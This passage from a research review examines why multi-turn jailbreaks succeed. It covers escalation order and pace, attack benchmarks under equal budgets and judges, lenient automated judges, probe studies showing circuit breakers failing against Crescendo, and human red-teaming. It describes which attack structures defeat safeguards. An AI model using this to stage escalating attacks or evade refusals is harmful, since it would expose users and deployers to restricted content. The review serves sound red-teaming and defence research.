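The low average for shuffled questions depends on the two Vicuna models, which are two sizes of the same system. Their success rates were 72 points lower with shuffled questions than with mild ones. Across the other five models, shuffled questions did slightly better, averaging 74 per cent against 69 for mild ones. The results show that badly ordered escalation can be much worse than no escalation on some models, but they do not support a general rule that it is worse.

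The Vicuna results are hard to reconcile with the accumulation hypothesis, which predicts that shuffling makes no difference. But shuffling has at least two effects. It breaks up the gradual progression, and it can put a blunt question near the start, where a refusal then stays in the history. If a film-club member asks on the second turn who the murderer is, the bot's refusal may affect the rest of the conversation even if the later questions are well chosen. An experimenter could separate these effects by comparing shuffled histories with and without an early refusal.

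The high success rate in the all-mild condition is also roughly what the accumulation hypothesis predicts, since the conversations were as long as the others and did not escalate. But the mild questions may also have worked by establishing a subject and getting the model to cooperate. The experiment had no condition with unrelated conversation of the same length, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

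### How fast the questions escalate

In the third experiment, Li and colleagues used the same seven models and 50 requests to compare seven rising schedules. Every schedule had four steps, never dropped to a lower grade and ended at the same grade. Only the size of the increases differed. Average success after the last step ranged from 71 to 90 per cent, and the best schedule varied by model. On one model, final success ranged from 10 to 100 per cent depending on the schedule.

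The schedules can also be used to check how noisy these figures are, because all seven began with the same increase. Success after that first step should have been about the same in all of them. On Mistral it was 38 per cent in three schedules, 80 per cent in three others and 54 per cent in the last. The difference between 38 and 80 is more than four standard errors, so sampling error among the goals is an unlikely cause. A plausible cause is that the schedules used different opening questions of the same grade. The best schedule for a model may therefore rank first partly because of the particular questions used, and its rank could change in repeated runs with new questions.

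At the second step, two of the seven schedules stayed at the first grade, and their average success rose by 10 and 12 points. The other five moved to a higher grade, and their average success rose by 26 to 33 points. In this rough comparison, an extra turn at the same grade helped somewhat, as both the accumulation and search explanations predict, but an escalating turn raised success by roughly 20 points more.

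This comparison favours organisation, but some of the extra 20 points may come from the current question rather than the build-up, because a sharper question can draw a more harmful answer whatever the history contains. Asking the same final question after each kind of second turn would isolate the effect of the build-up.

Success did not always increase as the conversation grew. In 14 of the 49 combinations of model and schedule, it was lower after the fourth step than after the third. In one case it fell from 90 per cent after the second step to 10 per cent after the fourth. These falls count against a simple accumulation hypothesis, because the history was longer each time. They also count against any simple rule that a smoother or longer approach makes the final request less likely to be refused, because all the schedules rose without stepping back.

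The schedules used different numbers of queries. On one model, the total ranged from 130 to 625 exchanges, and the schedule that used the most had the lowest final success. This is some evidence against the search explanation, but it is weak because difficult conversations may have needed more exchanges.

### Evidence from newer models

The three experiments support a modest version of the organisation hypothesis, that the content and order of earlier turns can change how often a jailbreak succeeds when the number of turns is the same. They do not show that gradual escalation is generally necessary, or that length has no effect. The ten models all date from 2023 or 2024, and the seven in the order and pace experiments were mostly small open-weight models. Several of them complied almost every time after any sensible build-up, so they are weak evidence about models that resist more strongly.

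*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that carefully structured conversations produced more safety failures than earlier multi-turn attacks while using a similar number of tokens. This is slight evidence that structure matters, since length alone would not explain the difference. However, the attacks also differed in wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

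*Boiling the Frog* (2026) tested the pace of escalation on more recent models acting as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Slow escalation was the most consistently effective pattern, but conversations that reached the harmful instruction early also succeeded often against some mid-tier models. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite carried out the harmful instruction more than 90 per cent of the time, wherever it appeared in the sequence. The results varied between models, as in the earlier tests of pace. Gemini, like Mistral, complied so often that an experimenter could learn little by rearranging the turns. The size of these effects may not carry over to chat, because an agent's harmful action differs from a harmful answer.

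The number of turns alone is less informative. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn attacks with single adversarial prompts for the same goals. The advantage of multi-turn attacks grew with the number of turns, and for some types of harm, success was up to 44.8 points higher in six-turn conversations. But the benchmark groups conversations by the number of turns a successful jailbreak required, so six-turn conversations may also differ from two-turn ones in their goals and wording. To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to assign the same goals to conversations of different lengths before knowing which ones succeed.

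*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* provides the clearest recent evidence against the idea that harmless opening turns generally increase compliance. In another condition, the user first asked a neutral factual question about the same class of institutions, received an answer, and then asked for the negative opinion. Compliance was 4 to 35 points lower than for the opinion question alone on all nine models. The average fall was about 18 points, and seven of the nine falls were statistically significant.

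This is the opposite of the Llama 2 result, in which a harmless opening raised the success of the next request from 36 to almost 100 per cent. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify why their results differ. The newer one used opinion questions, which models often declined because they lacked grounds for a verdict, and it had only one opening turn and no intermediate question. Still, an extra cooperative exchange on the relevant subject did not make the request more successful on any of the nine models. Priming may need later questions that connect it to the final request, or priming alone may have stopped working as models changed. Testing the factual opening on the same models, with and without an intermediate question, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

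## Comparisons of whole attacks under equal budgets and judges

Published attacks differ in their questions and in how many retries and fresh starts they allow, and most come with their own judge. A high success rate may therefore come from a generous budget or a lenient judge rather than from the way the attack arranges its turns. The experiments on order and pace kept budgets and judges roughly equal within one attack, while Zhang and colleagues kept them equal across five attacks.

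### How much repeated tries can achieve

The simplest form of the search explanation assumes K independent tries, each with the same chance of success p, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With ten tries per goal, an attack that works one time in ten can reach about 65 per cent of its goals even if its questions don't improve.

Resending a plain request can also be hard to beat. Chouldechova and colleagues reached a success rate of 83 per cent on Llama 2 7B Chat this way, while most of the 17 published attacks in the evaluation they re-examined had scored below 60 per cent. The number of tries was about the same, but the judge was different.

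The formula overstates what search can do when it uses one average value for p, because some goals are much harder than others and the later tries go mostly to those. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each goal its own chance of success and model those chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. In one of their simulations, the average chance is about 9 per cent, but many goals are well below that. Their formula then gives a success rate of about 41 per cent after ten tries and 74 per cent after a hundred. If every goal had the same 9 per cent chance, the rates would be 61 per cent and almost 100 per cent.

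When the number of tries K is large, the share of goals that still fail shrinks roughly in proportion to K⁻ᵅ. The exponent α (not the true success rate that α denoted earlier) is small when many goals have a chance of success close to zero. In this simulation α is 0.4, so making ten times as many tries reduces the remaining failures to about 40 per cent of what they were.

Attacks differ in this exponent, so their ranking can depend on the budget. Feng and colleagues compared two single-message attacks on GPT-4.1 Mini. One had the lower success rate on the first try but overtook the other by the fifteenth, and after 1,000 tries it led by 93 per cent to 75. Estimates based on 100 tries per goal, which assign a zero chance to any goal with no successes, predicted only 77 per cent for the attack that reached 93.

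Tries within one conversation also affect each other, because earlier refusals usually stay in the history. An attacker who rewrites a question after reading the reply may improve the odds, or may stay stuck on an approach that cannot work. Separate conversations don't carry over earlier refusals, but they still share a goal, a target and often a plan. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran two kinds of attack up to 15 times from the start, and some goals were never achieved.

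### Five attacks with fewer chances

The benchmark MT-JailBench runs five published attacks on the same 159 harmful goals, with the same model writing the attacker's messages. Under the large budget, each attack uses settings based on its original paper and may have up to 50 exchanges with the target. Under the small budget, each attack may have at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and it cannot start again after failing.

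A conversation could have at most five turns under either budget, so the additional exchanges went to retries and restarts. The comparison therefore tests the effect of more search rather than of accumulation over a longer conversation.

The table compares five attacks on GPT-5. Crescendo is the gradual-escalation attack by Russinovich and colleagues, and Foot-In-The-Door is the attack that Li and colleagues compared with repetition. The other three can backtrack or switch to a new plan when a conversation goes badly. "Own judge" means the judge that the benchmark assigns to that attack. The last two columns count a success only if three judges agree.

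| Attack on GPT-5 | Large budget, own judge, % | Small budget, own judge, % | Large budget, three judges, % | Small budget, three judges, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

With the smaller budget, Chain of Attack's success rate fell by 35 points, X-Teaming's by 25 and ActorBreaker's by 20. Crescendo's rates under the two budgets, 24.1 and 24.8 per cent, differed by a single goal. The pattern was similar on GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, where ActorBreaker's rate fell by 27 to 36 points and Crescendo's changes ranged from a 3-point fall to a 5-point rise.

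Crescendo's stable success rate across the two budgets is hard to explain by search alone. If its 24 per cent under the large budget had come from equal, independent tries, a fifth as many tries would have produced about 5 per cent. However, Crescendo may never have used most of the additional exchanges, because in this benchmark it retries only after an outright refusal and otherwise moves on to the next turn. The result shows that ten exchanges were enough for Crescendo, but ten still left room for several retries.

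### The same replies under three judges

All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions. Two, taken from Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door, answered yes or no. The third scored replies from 1 to 5, and the benchmark used it for the other three attacks.

The judges' instructions differ most on partial compliance. For one of the yes-or-no judges, they include an example of a reply that declines the request, then offers something on the same subject, and still counts as a success. If the film-club bot refuses to reveal the ending but mentions that the missing letter turns up in the last scene, that judge might record a success and the five-point judge a middling score.

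| Attack on GPT-4o | Large budget, own judge, % | Small budget, own judge, % | Large budget, three judges, % | Small budget, three judges, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |

Foot-In-The-Door's success rate fell from 86.8 to 17.6 per cent when all three judges had to agree. At least one of the other judges rejected about 110 of the 138 successes that its own judge had counted. The judge from Chain of Attack is also lenient, yet it accepted fewer than half of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may overfit to it. Rates for Crescendo and X-Teaming fell far less, but these attacks already used the five-point judge, the strictest of the three.

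Counting only unanimous verdicts can miss real successes. If each of the three judges recognised 90 per cent of real successes and their errors were independent, all three would agree on only 73 per cent of them. The judges are also one model with three sets of instructions, so they may share errors that requiring unanimity cannot remove. An attack normally stops when its own judge reports a success, so a lenient judge can end a conversation that might have gone on to produce a clearer success. Foot-In-The-Door might have scored higher than 17.6 per cent if a strict judge had guided it from the start.

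Other work gives similar reasons to distrust a single verdict. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests a defence against multi-turn attacks, reports only moderate correlations between judges, even those of the same style. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) put the same question to the same judge ten times. Across four attacks, including Crescendo, success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when all ten verdicts had to be "harmful". The fall disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's answers. They treat the single-verdict figures as inflated, but requiring ten out of ten is harsh, because a judge that recognises a real success 90 per cent of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35 per cent of the time. The evaluation set also had only ten prompts.

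Human labels provide a better check. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful and found about 78 per cent of them harmless. The replies came from single-message attacks on four open-weight models, and the share depends on which attacks and models the team sampled, so it is weak evidence of the error rate for staged attacks. But it shows that automated judges can be wrong about most of the replies they flag.

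### When search and lenient judging combine

A larger budget also creates more chances for the judge to make a mistake. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly marks 2 per cent of the replies as successes. The measured success rate would be 18 per cent after ten replies per goal and 64 per cent after fifty. *A Coin Flip for Safety* identifies this problem in an attack that draws up to 10,000 replies per goal, and finds that it gains more from judge errors than other attacks do.

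The larger budget in MT-JailBench apparently raised success rates mostly through real successes rather than false positives. On GPT-5, the smaller budget cut Chain of Attack's success rate by 43 per cent under its own judge and by 46 per cent when three judges had to agree. For ActorBreaker, the cuts were 57 and 59 per cent. If the extra tries had added only false positives that the other judges could spot, the three-judge rates would have stayed about the same.

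With equal budgets and the same judge, X-Teaming had the best result on GPT-5, succeeding on 40 goals (25.2 per cent) to Crescendo's 29. That lead is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Crescendo came first on GPT-4o and both Llama models.

Under equal conditions, the gap between the best and worst attacks shrank from 57 points to 18 on GPT-5 but grew from 28 to 50 on GPT-4o. Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door, the attacks at the two ends of that 50-point range, both escalate gradually. Even allowing for the problem of timing, gradual escalation alone does not seem to be enough, and a good deal depends on the particular questions.

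A larger comparison covers 21 models, with up to 20 exchanges and only the five-point judge. Crescendo's success rate was 21 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5, 63 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro and 87 per cent on Ministral 3 8B, the lowest and highest being the first and last of these. It outperformed X-Teaming on 13 of the 21 models. A staged attack can thus succeed often on fairly recent models without an especially large budget, but the ranking of attacks on one model does not reliably predict their ranking on another.

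### Which part of the software matters

Zhang and colleagues also divided the attack software into parts. One part writes the next question, another revises failed questions, and a third decides whether to continue, retry or stop. They started with Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from another attack. The target was GPT-4o, and they allowed up to 20 exchanges.

The component that writes the successive questions accounted for most of the variation in success. Retry rules and revision had moderate effects. The two attacks with the best question writers, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each new question after reading the model's previous reply, while the other three plan their questions in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why those two question writers did better, but the attacks also differ in many other ways.

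The finding is provisional because it comes from one target model and the parts had to be simplified to fit together. Foot-In-The-Door lost one of its two ways of revising a failed question, and Chain of Attack could no longer return to an earlier turn. The limits on exchanges and retries also restricted how much the retry rules could affect the results. These rules might have mattered more under a budget of 50 exchanges.

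The finding fits the organisation hypothesis, since the content of the questions mattered more than the rules for repeating them. It does not show which stage matters, because the same software module writes the harmless opening, the ambiguous middle and the final request. Replacing the module changes all three, so if the chat model then refuses, any of them could be the reason. To measure the effect of one stage, an experimenter would have to keep the same question writer for the whole conversation and replace only that stage's questions.

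Another experiment compared an attack that used the same general plan in every run, relying on random variation in the wording, with one that used a different plan each time. The single-plan attack succeeded on many goals within a few runs, while the other improved more slowly, but their success rates were similar after 15 runs. Their questions were also about equally varied when averaged over all turns. Random variation around a single plan can therefore provide much of the benefit of search, which is a reason to count complete runs as part of the budget.

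### Attackers that adapt

Li and colleagues tested the attacker's planning more directly. They ran three versions of one attack on 100 goals. All three versions had seven turns and the same number of retries. The first followed a fixed plan. The second chose among several plans based on how well they had scored. In the third, a language model read the whole conversation before deciding what to do next.

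| Target | Fixed plan, % | Choice by score, % | Full adaptation, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 | 64 | 82 |

Success rose from each version to the next on all four target models. On GPT-4o, the first gain of 10 points could be chance with 100 goals, but the total gain of 28 points is more than four standard errors. The versions had equal numbers of turns and retries, so the gain did not come from a larger interaction budget. It may still have come partly from a wider search, because the second and third versions could draw on several plans and the first on only one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the planning resources and the decision method changed together.

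Seven-turn conversations that followed a fixed plan succeeded 54 per cent of the time. In the experiment on repetition, which used goals from the same test set, single direct requests to GPT-4o succeeded 12 per cent of the time. The figures come from different experiments, and the fixed-plan version could retry, so the 42-point difference does not isolate the effect of the earlier turns.

The benefit of adaptation is also hard to attribute to one stage. An attacker that reads the model's replies can spend longer on priming, soften an ambiguous question that went too far, or wait for a better moment to make the final request. The result shows that adapting to the replies helps, which may be why fixed scripts and escalation schedules work so unevenly across models.

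### How much of the staged advantage this explains

Search and lenient judging account for most of the reported success of some attacks. On GPT-5, controlling for both removed 86 per cent of Chain of Attack's success and 89 per cent of Foot-In-The-Door's, but only 24 per cent of Crescendo's. On GPT-4o, it removed only 9 per cent of Crescendo's.

The loss cannot be divided neatly between the two causes. For Chain of Attack on GPT-5, the smaller budget alone removed 35 points and the stricter judging alone removed 60. Together they removed 70 rather than 95, because many of the successes that depended on a large budget also depended on a lenient judge.

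MT-JailBench does not measure the advantage of staging, because it has no condition in which plain requests get the same ten exchanges and the same three judges. The results on repetition allow a rough estimate. Ten fresh attempts at a plain request could match the 71 per cent for gradual escalation on GPT-4o, but only if all the goals were equally difficult. If the chances of success varied between goals with α = 0.4, as in the simulation by Feng and colleagues, ten attempts would succeed for about 47 per cent of the goals and close about three-fifths of the 59-point gap between direct requests and escalation. However, 0.4 is not an estimate for GPT-4o, and the true share could be well below three-fifths if that model consistently refuses most of the goals.

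Crescendo's result under both controls gives a second estimate of how much the earlier turns contribute. With ten exchanges and three retries per turn, it had at most four tries at its final question. Four tries with a 12 per cent chance each would succeed for at most 40 per cent of goals, but Crescendo reached 67 per cent on GPT-4o under the strictest judging. The comparison is loose because the goals came from a different test set, but it suggests that the earlier turns account for a sizeable part of Crescendo's success.

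Multi-turn conversations also have an advantage in tests with a single attempt. *MultiBreak* found this advantage over single adversarial prompts, though some search may have gone into collecting its conversations. Kumarappan and Mujoo avoid that objection by using scripted conversations, and the conversation history still made a large difference to GPT-4o Mini on illegal activities.

Search and lenient judging can therefore explain most of the reported success of the weaker attacks, and perhaps half or more, though probably not all, of the advantage of escalation over a single plain request on a model like GPT-4o. Success rates of 80 or 90 per cent are poor evidence of what the stages contribute unless plain requests were tested with the same budget and judge.

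## What happens inside the model as the conversation grows

If the earlier turns help an attack succeed, they must change how the model processes the final request. Researchers can look for that change in open-weight models, because they can record what these models compute at every step.

### Internal representations and probes

A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it in a series of layers. These vectors are the model's internal representations. Llama-3-8B, Meta's 2024 open model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens, so the same sentence has different vectors after different conversations.

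A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such vectors. For the film-club bot, an experimenter could record the vectors for thousands of replies, half of which reveal an ending, and train a probe to tell the two halves apart. The probe could then label each token of a new reply. High accuracy would show that the vectors contain information that separates the two groups, but the probe might be detecting something other than the spoiler, since replies that reveal endings may also be longer or name more characters. High accuracy also would not show that the information affects whether the bot refuses.

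### Circuit breakers and gradual escalation

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used probes to study Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually. They compared the standard chat version of Llama-3-8B with a version that other researchers had hardened with circuit breakers.

Circuit breakers are a form of extra training that disrupts harmful output at the level of the vectors. The trainers keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. On harmless text, they train the new model to keep its vectors close to the original ones. On harmful text, they minimise

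max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where h is the original vector, h′ is the new one, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. This penalty reaches zero when the two vectors are at right angles. The hardened model's state on harmful text then no longer resembles the state that used to produce such text, and its output may break down into nonsense.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on ten restricted goals, with 20 attempts per goal and up to ten turns and ten backtracks per attempt. The attacks succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time against the hardened model. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8 per cent for single-turn attacks that the training had not covered.

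These two figures come from different experiments, so differences in goals, judges and budgets may explain part of the gap. The comparison is cleaner within the study, where Crescendo succeeded 64.2 per cent of the time against the standard model, so hardening lowered its success by only 10 points, or about two standard errors. Success against the hardened model also varied widely by goal, from 7 per cent to 94 per cent.

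### The same reply after more or less history

The automated judge's verdicts did not always match the team's definition of success, so for the internal analysis they ran five attacks by hand and checked the results themselves. All five succeeded against both models.

The probes were trained on replies from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. Every token in a harmful reply counted as harmful, even a word like "the". On tokens kept back for testing, the probes were 99.7 per cent accurate for the standard model and 99.9 per cent for the hardened one.

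The test was easier than it looks from those figures. The exchanges came from the datasets used to train the circuit breakers, and the team probed the hardened model at the layer where that training had pushed the two sets apart. They also seem to have split the data by token, not by reply. If so, tokens from one reply could appear in both the training and test data, and the probe could succeed partly by recognising replies it was trained on.

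The main experiment kept the final reply of each attack fixed and varied how much of the earlier conversation came before it. With k = 1, the model processed only the final request and the reply. With k = 2, it also processed the exchange just before that request, and each further step added an earlier exchange until the whole conversation was included. The model generated no new text, so any change in the probe's labels came from the added history.

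In both models, the share of the reply that the probe labelled harmful tended to fall as the history grew. The sharpest fall usually came between k = 1 and k = 2, though one of the five attacks was an exception. After the full conversation, the reply's tokens were closer to the harmless training examples than to the harmful ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo may work because each message lacks explicit harmful context, so the model's state stays in a "benign" region and the model complies. On this account, by the last turn the history contains everything the model needs to write the restricted content, but the model's state still resembles its state for harmless text. Circuit breakers would then fail because nothing in that state triggers them.

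The exchange restored at k = 2 comes from the end of the ambiguity stage, not from priming. This doesn't show that the last ambiguous question accounts for most of the effect, because the researchers always restored the latest exchange first and added the opening only after all the later text was there. Restoring the opening first might also have produced a large fall. Similarly, the credit for each stage in the film-club table depended on which other stages were present. In the Llama 2 test, the opening made a large difference even after a successful middle request, although that test measured compliance, not a probe's labels.

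Continuation framing may explain part of the sharp fall. Suppose a club member's last message is "And what happens then?" At k = 1, the bot processes a full account of the ending after a question that doesn't identify the film. With one earlier exchange restored, the bot can tell which film the question is about, so the probe's labels may change partly because the question now makes sense.

The experiment also did not test unrelated conversations of equal length, so it cannot separate the organisation hypothesis from the accumulation hypothesis. The probes were trained on replies to single messages, and any long history might make a reply look less like the harmful examples. All five attacks succeeded, so the experiment cannot show whether a "benign" reading distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. The two models are also closely related, and Crescendo was the only attack method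 tested.

### The model's own compliance or the text in front of it

The comparison with the foot-in-the-door effect left open whether a model complies because it complied earlier or because a cooperative reply would naturally continue the earlier text. Bullwinkel and colleagues came close to testing this by placing the same final reply after four kinds of input.

| Input before the fixed final reply | Share of the reply labelled harmful |
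|---|---|
| Full conversation | Low |
| Same text as one user message | Almost the same as for the full conversation |
| Full conversation with the model's earlier replies masked | Higher in some attacks, little changed in others |
| Direct request, with no history | Much higher |

For the one-message version, the researchers removed the markers that identify the model's own turns, so that the whole history appeared to come from the user. This hardly changed the probe's labels, and the model still generally produced the restricted content when it wrote its own reply. If commitment to its earlier answers were the main cause, removing the signs that it had given those answers should have weakened the effect. The result therefore supports continuation over commitment, at least for these five conversations. The test was imperfect because the text still read like a dialogue and half of it was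 in the model's own style.

Masking tested the influence of the earlier replies by preventing the final reply from attending to them. In some attacks, the share labelled harmful rose, so the earlier replies had helped to make the final one look harmless. In others it barely changed, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages had more influence there. The experiment may understate the importance of the earlier replies. If the mask blocked only direct attention to them, the final reply could still get information about them from the vectors of later user messages.

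*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* reports that an internal signal associated with refusal fell most after the first exchange, and attributes the decline to the model's earlier compliance.

The direct request raised the share labelled harmful in every attack. This fits the Llama 2 result, in which an explicit final request almost always failed. But the direct request replaced both the conversation history and the final wording. To find out which change mattered, an experimenter would need to put the explicit request after the full conversation.

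Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite other researchers who found that multi-turn jailbreaks often still work when condensed into one message. Together, these results suggest that the text of a conversation does much more to weaken a model than its division into turns.

Turns may still be important for producing that text. In a real chat, the user can get the model's replies only by asking for them, so the researchers do not consider their one-message version a practical attack. The number of turns is then a poor measure of risk, because ten exchanges that yield nothing relevant may matter less than two that yield a useful passage. The difference between a staged attack and a many-shot prompt may also affect how the user assembles the text more than how the model processes it.

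### Whether the harm is hidden from the model

Husieva and Alvarez reached a nearly opposite conclusion about what the model represents. They studied Crescendo and two other attacks on three models with seven to nine billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They recorded the vector at the end of the user's message, before the model had begun to answer, rather than analysing the reply.

They averaged the vectors for harmful conversations and for harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "harmfulness direction". They then used AUROC to measure how well position along this direction separated the two kinds of conversation. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

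Separation improved from the early turns to the late ones and was best when the model had the full history. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. They also derived a direction by comparing successful and failed attacks. This direction may partly reflect refusal, and it aligned only weakly with the harmfulness direction. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

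The two sets of results may be compatible, because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on single-turn exchanges, while the clearest direction in the later study came from multi-turn conversations. A signal of harm might take a different form in a long conversation, one that a probe trained on single turns would miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track some difference other than harmfulness. On this interpretation, the "benign" readings show that single-turn defences generalise poorly, but not that the model fails to represent the harm.

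In the later study, Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the separation may improve because requests usually become more explicit towards the end of an attack. A direction that separates attack conversations from ordinary dialogue could also reflect the attacker's style of questioning. Neither study changed the vectors to see whether refusals returned. That experiment would help show whether the model was using the signal, which matters for designing detectors built on internal signals.

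The studies also found different effects from merging the conversation into one message. Husieva and Alvarez found that this generally weakened the separation, whereas the earlier team saw almost no change in its probe's labels. Turn boundaries may therefore affect the vectors. But a weaker harm signal does not necessarily mean the model became more likely to comply, so this is only mild evidence that the boundaries affect an attack's success.

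### An equation for when output turns bad

In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026), two physicists at George Washington University, propose an equation for the point at which a model's output changes from desirable to undesirable. An earlier preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), applied the same idea to small models that run on devices without an internet connection. The journal *Patterns* published a version of the work in October 2026, as reported in Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*.

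The equation uses three vectors. B is the average vector for phrases typical of desirable output, D is the average for phrases typical of undesirable output, and C is the average over the conversation so far. The dot product of two vectors, written with a raised dot, is large when both are long and point in a similar direction. The central quantity is

x = C · (D − B).

If x is positive, the conversation lies closer to the undesirable side by this measure, and the next output should be undesirable at once. If x is negative, the model should begin with desirable output. It may still change later, because each sentence that it writes becomes part of the conversation. The predicted number of desirable sentences or phrases before the change is approximately

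n* = [C · (D − B)] / [B · (B − D)] × exp(B · (C − B)).

This delayed change occurs only if B · D is greater than B · B, in which case desirable text itself pulls the model towards undesirable text. Otherwise the output should stay desirable.

Suppose that for the film-club bot, B stands for discussion without spoilers and D for revealing the ending, with the invented values B · B = 1, B · D = 1.2, C · B = 2 and C · D = 1.6. Then n* = (−0.4 / −0.2) × e¹, or about 5.4, so the bot should reveal the ending after roughly six harmless sentences. If a few more questions raised C · D to 1.9, n* would fall to 1.4, and two sentences should be enough. At 2.1, x would be positive and the bot should reveal the ending immediately. A small change in the history can have a large effect near the boundary.

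### How well the equation has held up

Johnson and Huo tested the equation on seven models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters. They gave each model three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, and predicted whether undesirable output would come at once or after a delay. The predictions were correct in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 excluding two borderline ones. Europa Press also reports 18 of 19 in *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), a news report on the published paper.

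This tests two broad categories, not the exact value of n*. The researchers compare their result with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, but always guessing the more common category could score higher. The 21 cases also share three questions and a few model families, so they are not independent. Huo and Johnson (2026) mention both caveats in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*. That later paper extends the theory to any number of layers, but its 19 correct predictions out of 21 come from the same seven models, so they add little new evidence. It also states that the mechanism does not cover every kind of failure.

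In another test, Johnson and Huo simulated a complete transformer layer, the basic unit of these models, with 50 sets of random weights. The simpler form of the theory predicted a change at the fourth step, and the simulated layers changed after 5.1 steps on average. This suggests that the extra components of a real layer don't necessarily destroy the effect, although results from random weights are weak evidence about a trained chat model.

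In the test most relevant to conversation length, Johnson and Huo estimated how three features of a conversation changed the odds that the next reply would be undesirable. They used 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm.

| Feature of the conversation so far | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48–6.42 |
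| Undesirable content in the user's latest message | 2.70 | 1.75–4.18 |
| Length | 1.04 | 0.92–1.17 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Length made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for the other features, which is evidence against a simple accumulation hypothesis in this setting. The pattern doesn't exclude every rival account, although the researchers claim it does. A user who keeps returning to the same delusion could draw undesirable replies throughout a conversation without the earlier replies causing the later ones. The analysis used labels for each message, not the vectors in the equation, so it supports the formula less strongly than the general idea that bad content tends to persist.

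### Whether the equation applies to staged attacks

None of these tests involved a user trying to get past a refusal in stages. The seven models in the main test belong to the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, which continue text and were not trained to refuse requests, so testing them can show how output drifts but not how a refusal fails. Johnson and Huo relate their equation to a published test of commercial chatbots that escalated in four stages, but they match its general features to the theory and do not predict its results from the chatbots' vectors.

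The share of undesirable content, the strongest predictor in the conversation data, also fits staged attacks poorly because it stays near zero until late in the conversation. The equation could still apply if ambiguous questions moved C towards D without any undesirable statement. An experimenter could check this by calculating x at every turn of a staged attack and of an innocent conversation of the same length.

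A test reported by Europa Press is more relevant to staging. The team asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, harming people and self-harm in two different orders. The answers were all undesirable in one order and all acceptable in the other. Since the questions were the same, this supports the organisation hypothesis over accumulation. The test shows that order can matter, but not how often, and in experiments by Li and colleagues, shuffling the questions had very different effects on different models.

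The equation also seems to conflict with Bullwinkel and colleagues' explanation. Under the equation, undesirable output appears only after a conversation crosses a boundary, but in their probe readings a successful attack stays on the harmless side to the end. Both could be right if they concern different directions among the vectors. On Pythia-12B, the largest of the seven models, Johnson and Huo found that the line from B to D overlapped only partly with a direction associated with refusal, with cosines of 0.38 to 0.65 on the contested subjects. Measuring this line and the harmfulness probe on the same staged conversations would show whether the model drifts towards restricted content while its state still resembles that for harmless text.

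## Tests by people and records from deployed chatbots

In most of the experiments so far, a script or a second language model played the attacker. Human testers choose their own tactics and change them when a conversation goes badly, and real attackers also choose their own goals. Their conversations are better evidence of what people do to get past a refusal, but it is harder to tell from them why a tactic works, because nobody changed one part of the conversation while keeping the rest the same.

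### Human testers against hardened models

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this kind and involved the data company Scale AI. Experienced testers attacked four hardened versions of Llama-3-8B, using 240 goals from HarmBench, a public test set. (Li, Han and colleagues are a different team from the Li and colleagues who compared repetition with gradual escalation.)

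Each tester had up to 30 minutes per goal and could send any number of messages in an ordinary chat window. If the first tester achieved only part of the goal, a second started again without seeing the earlier attempt. A third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. An attempt counted as a success only if the tester, a human reviewer and finally GPT-4o all classified it as one.

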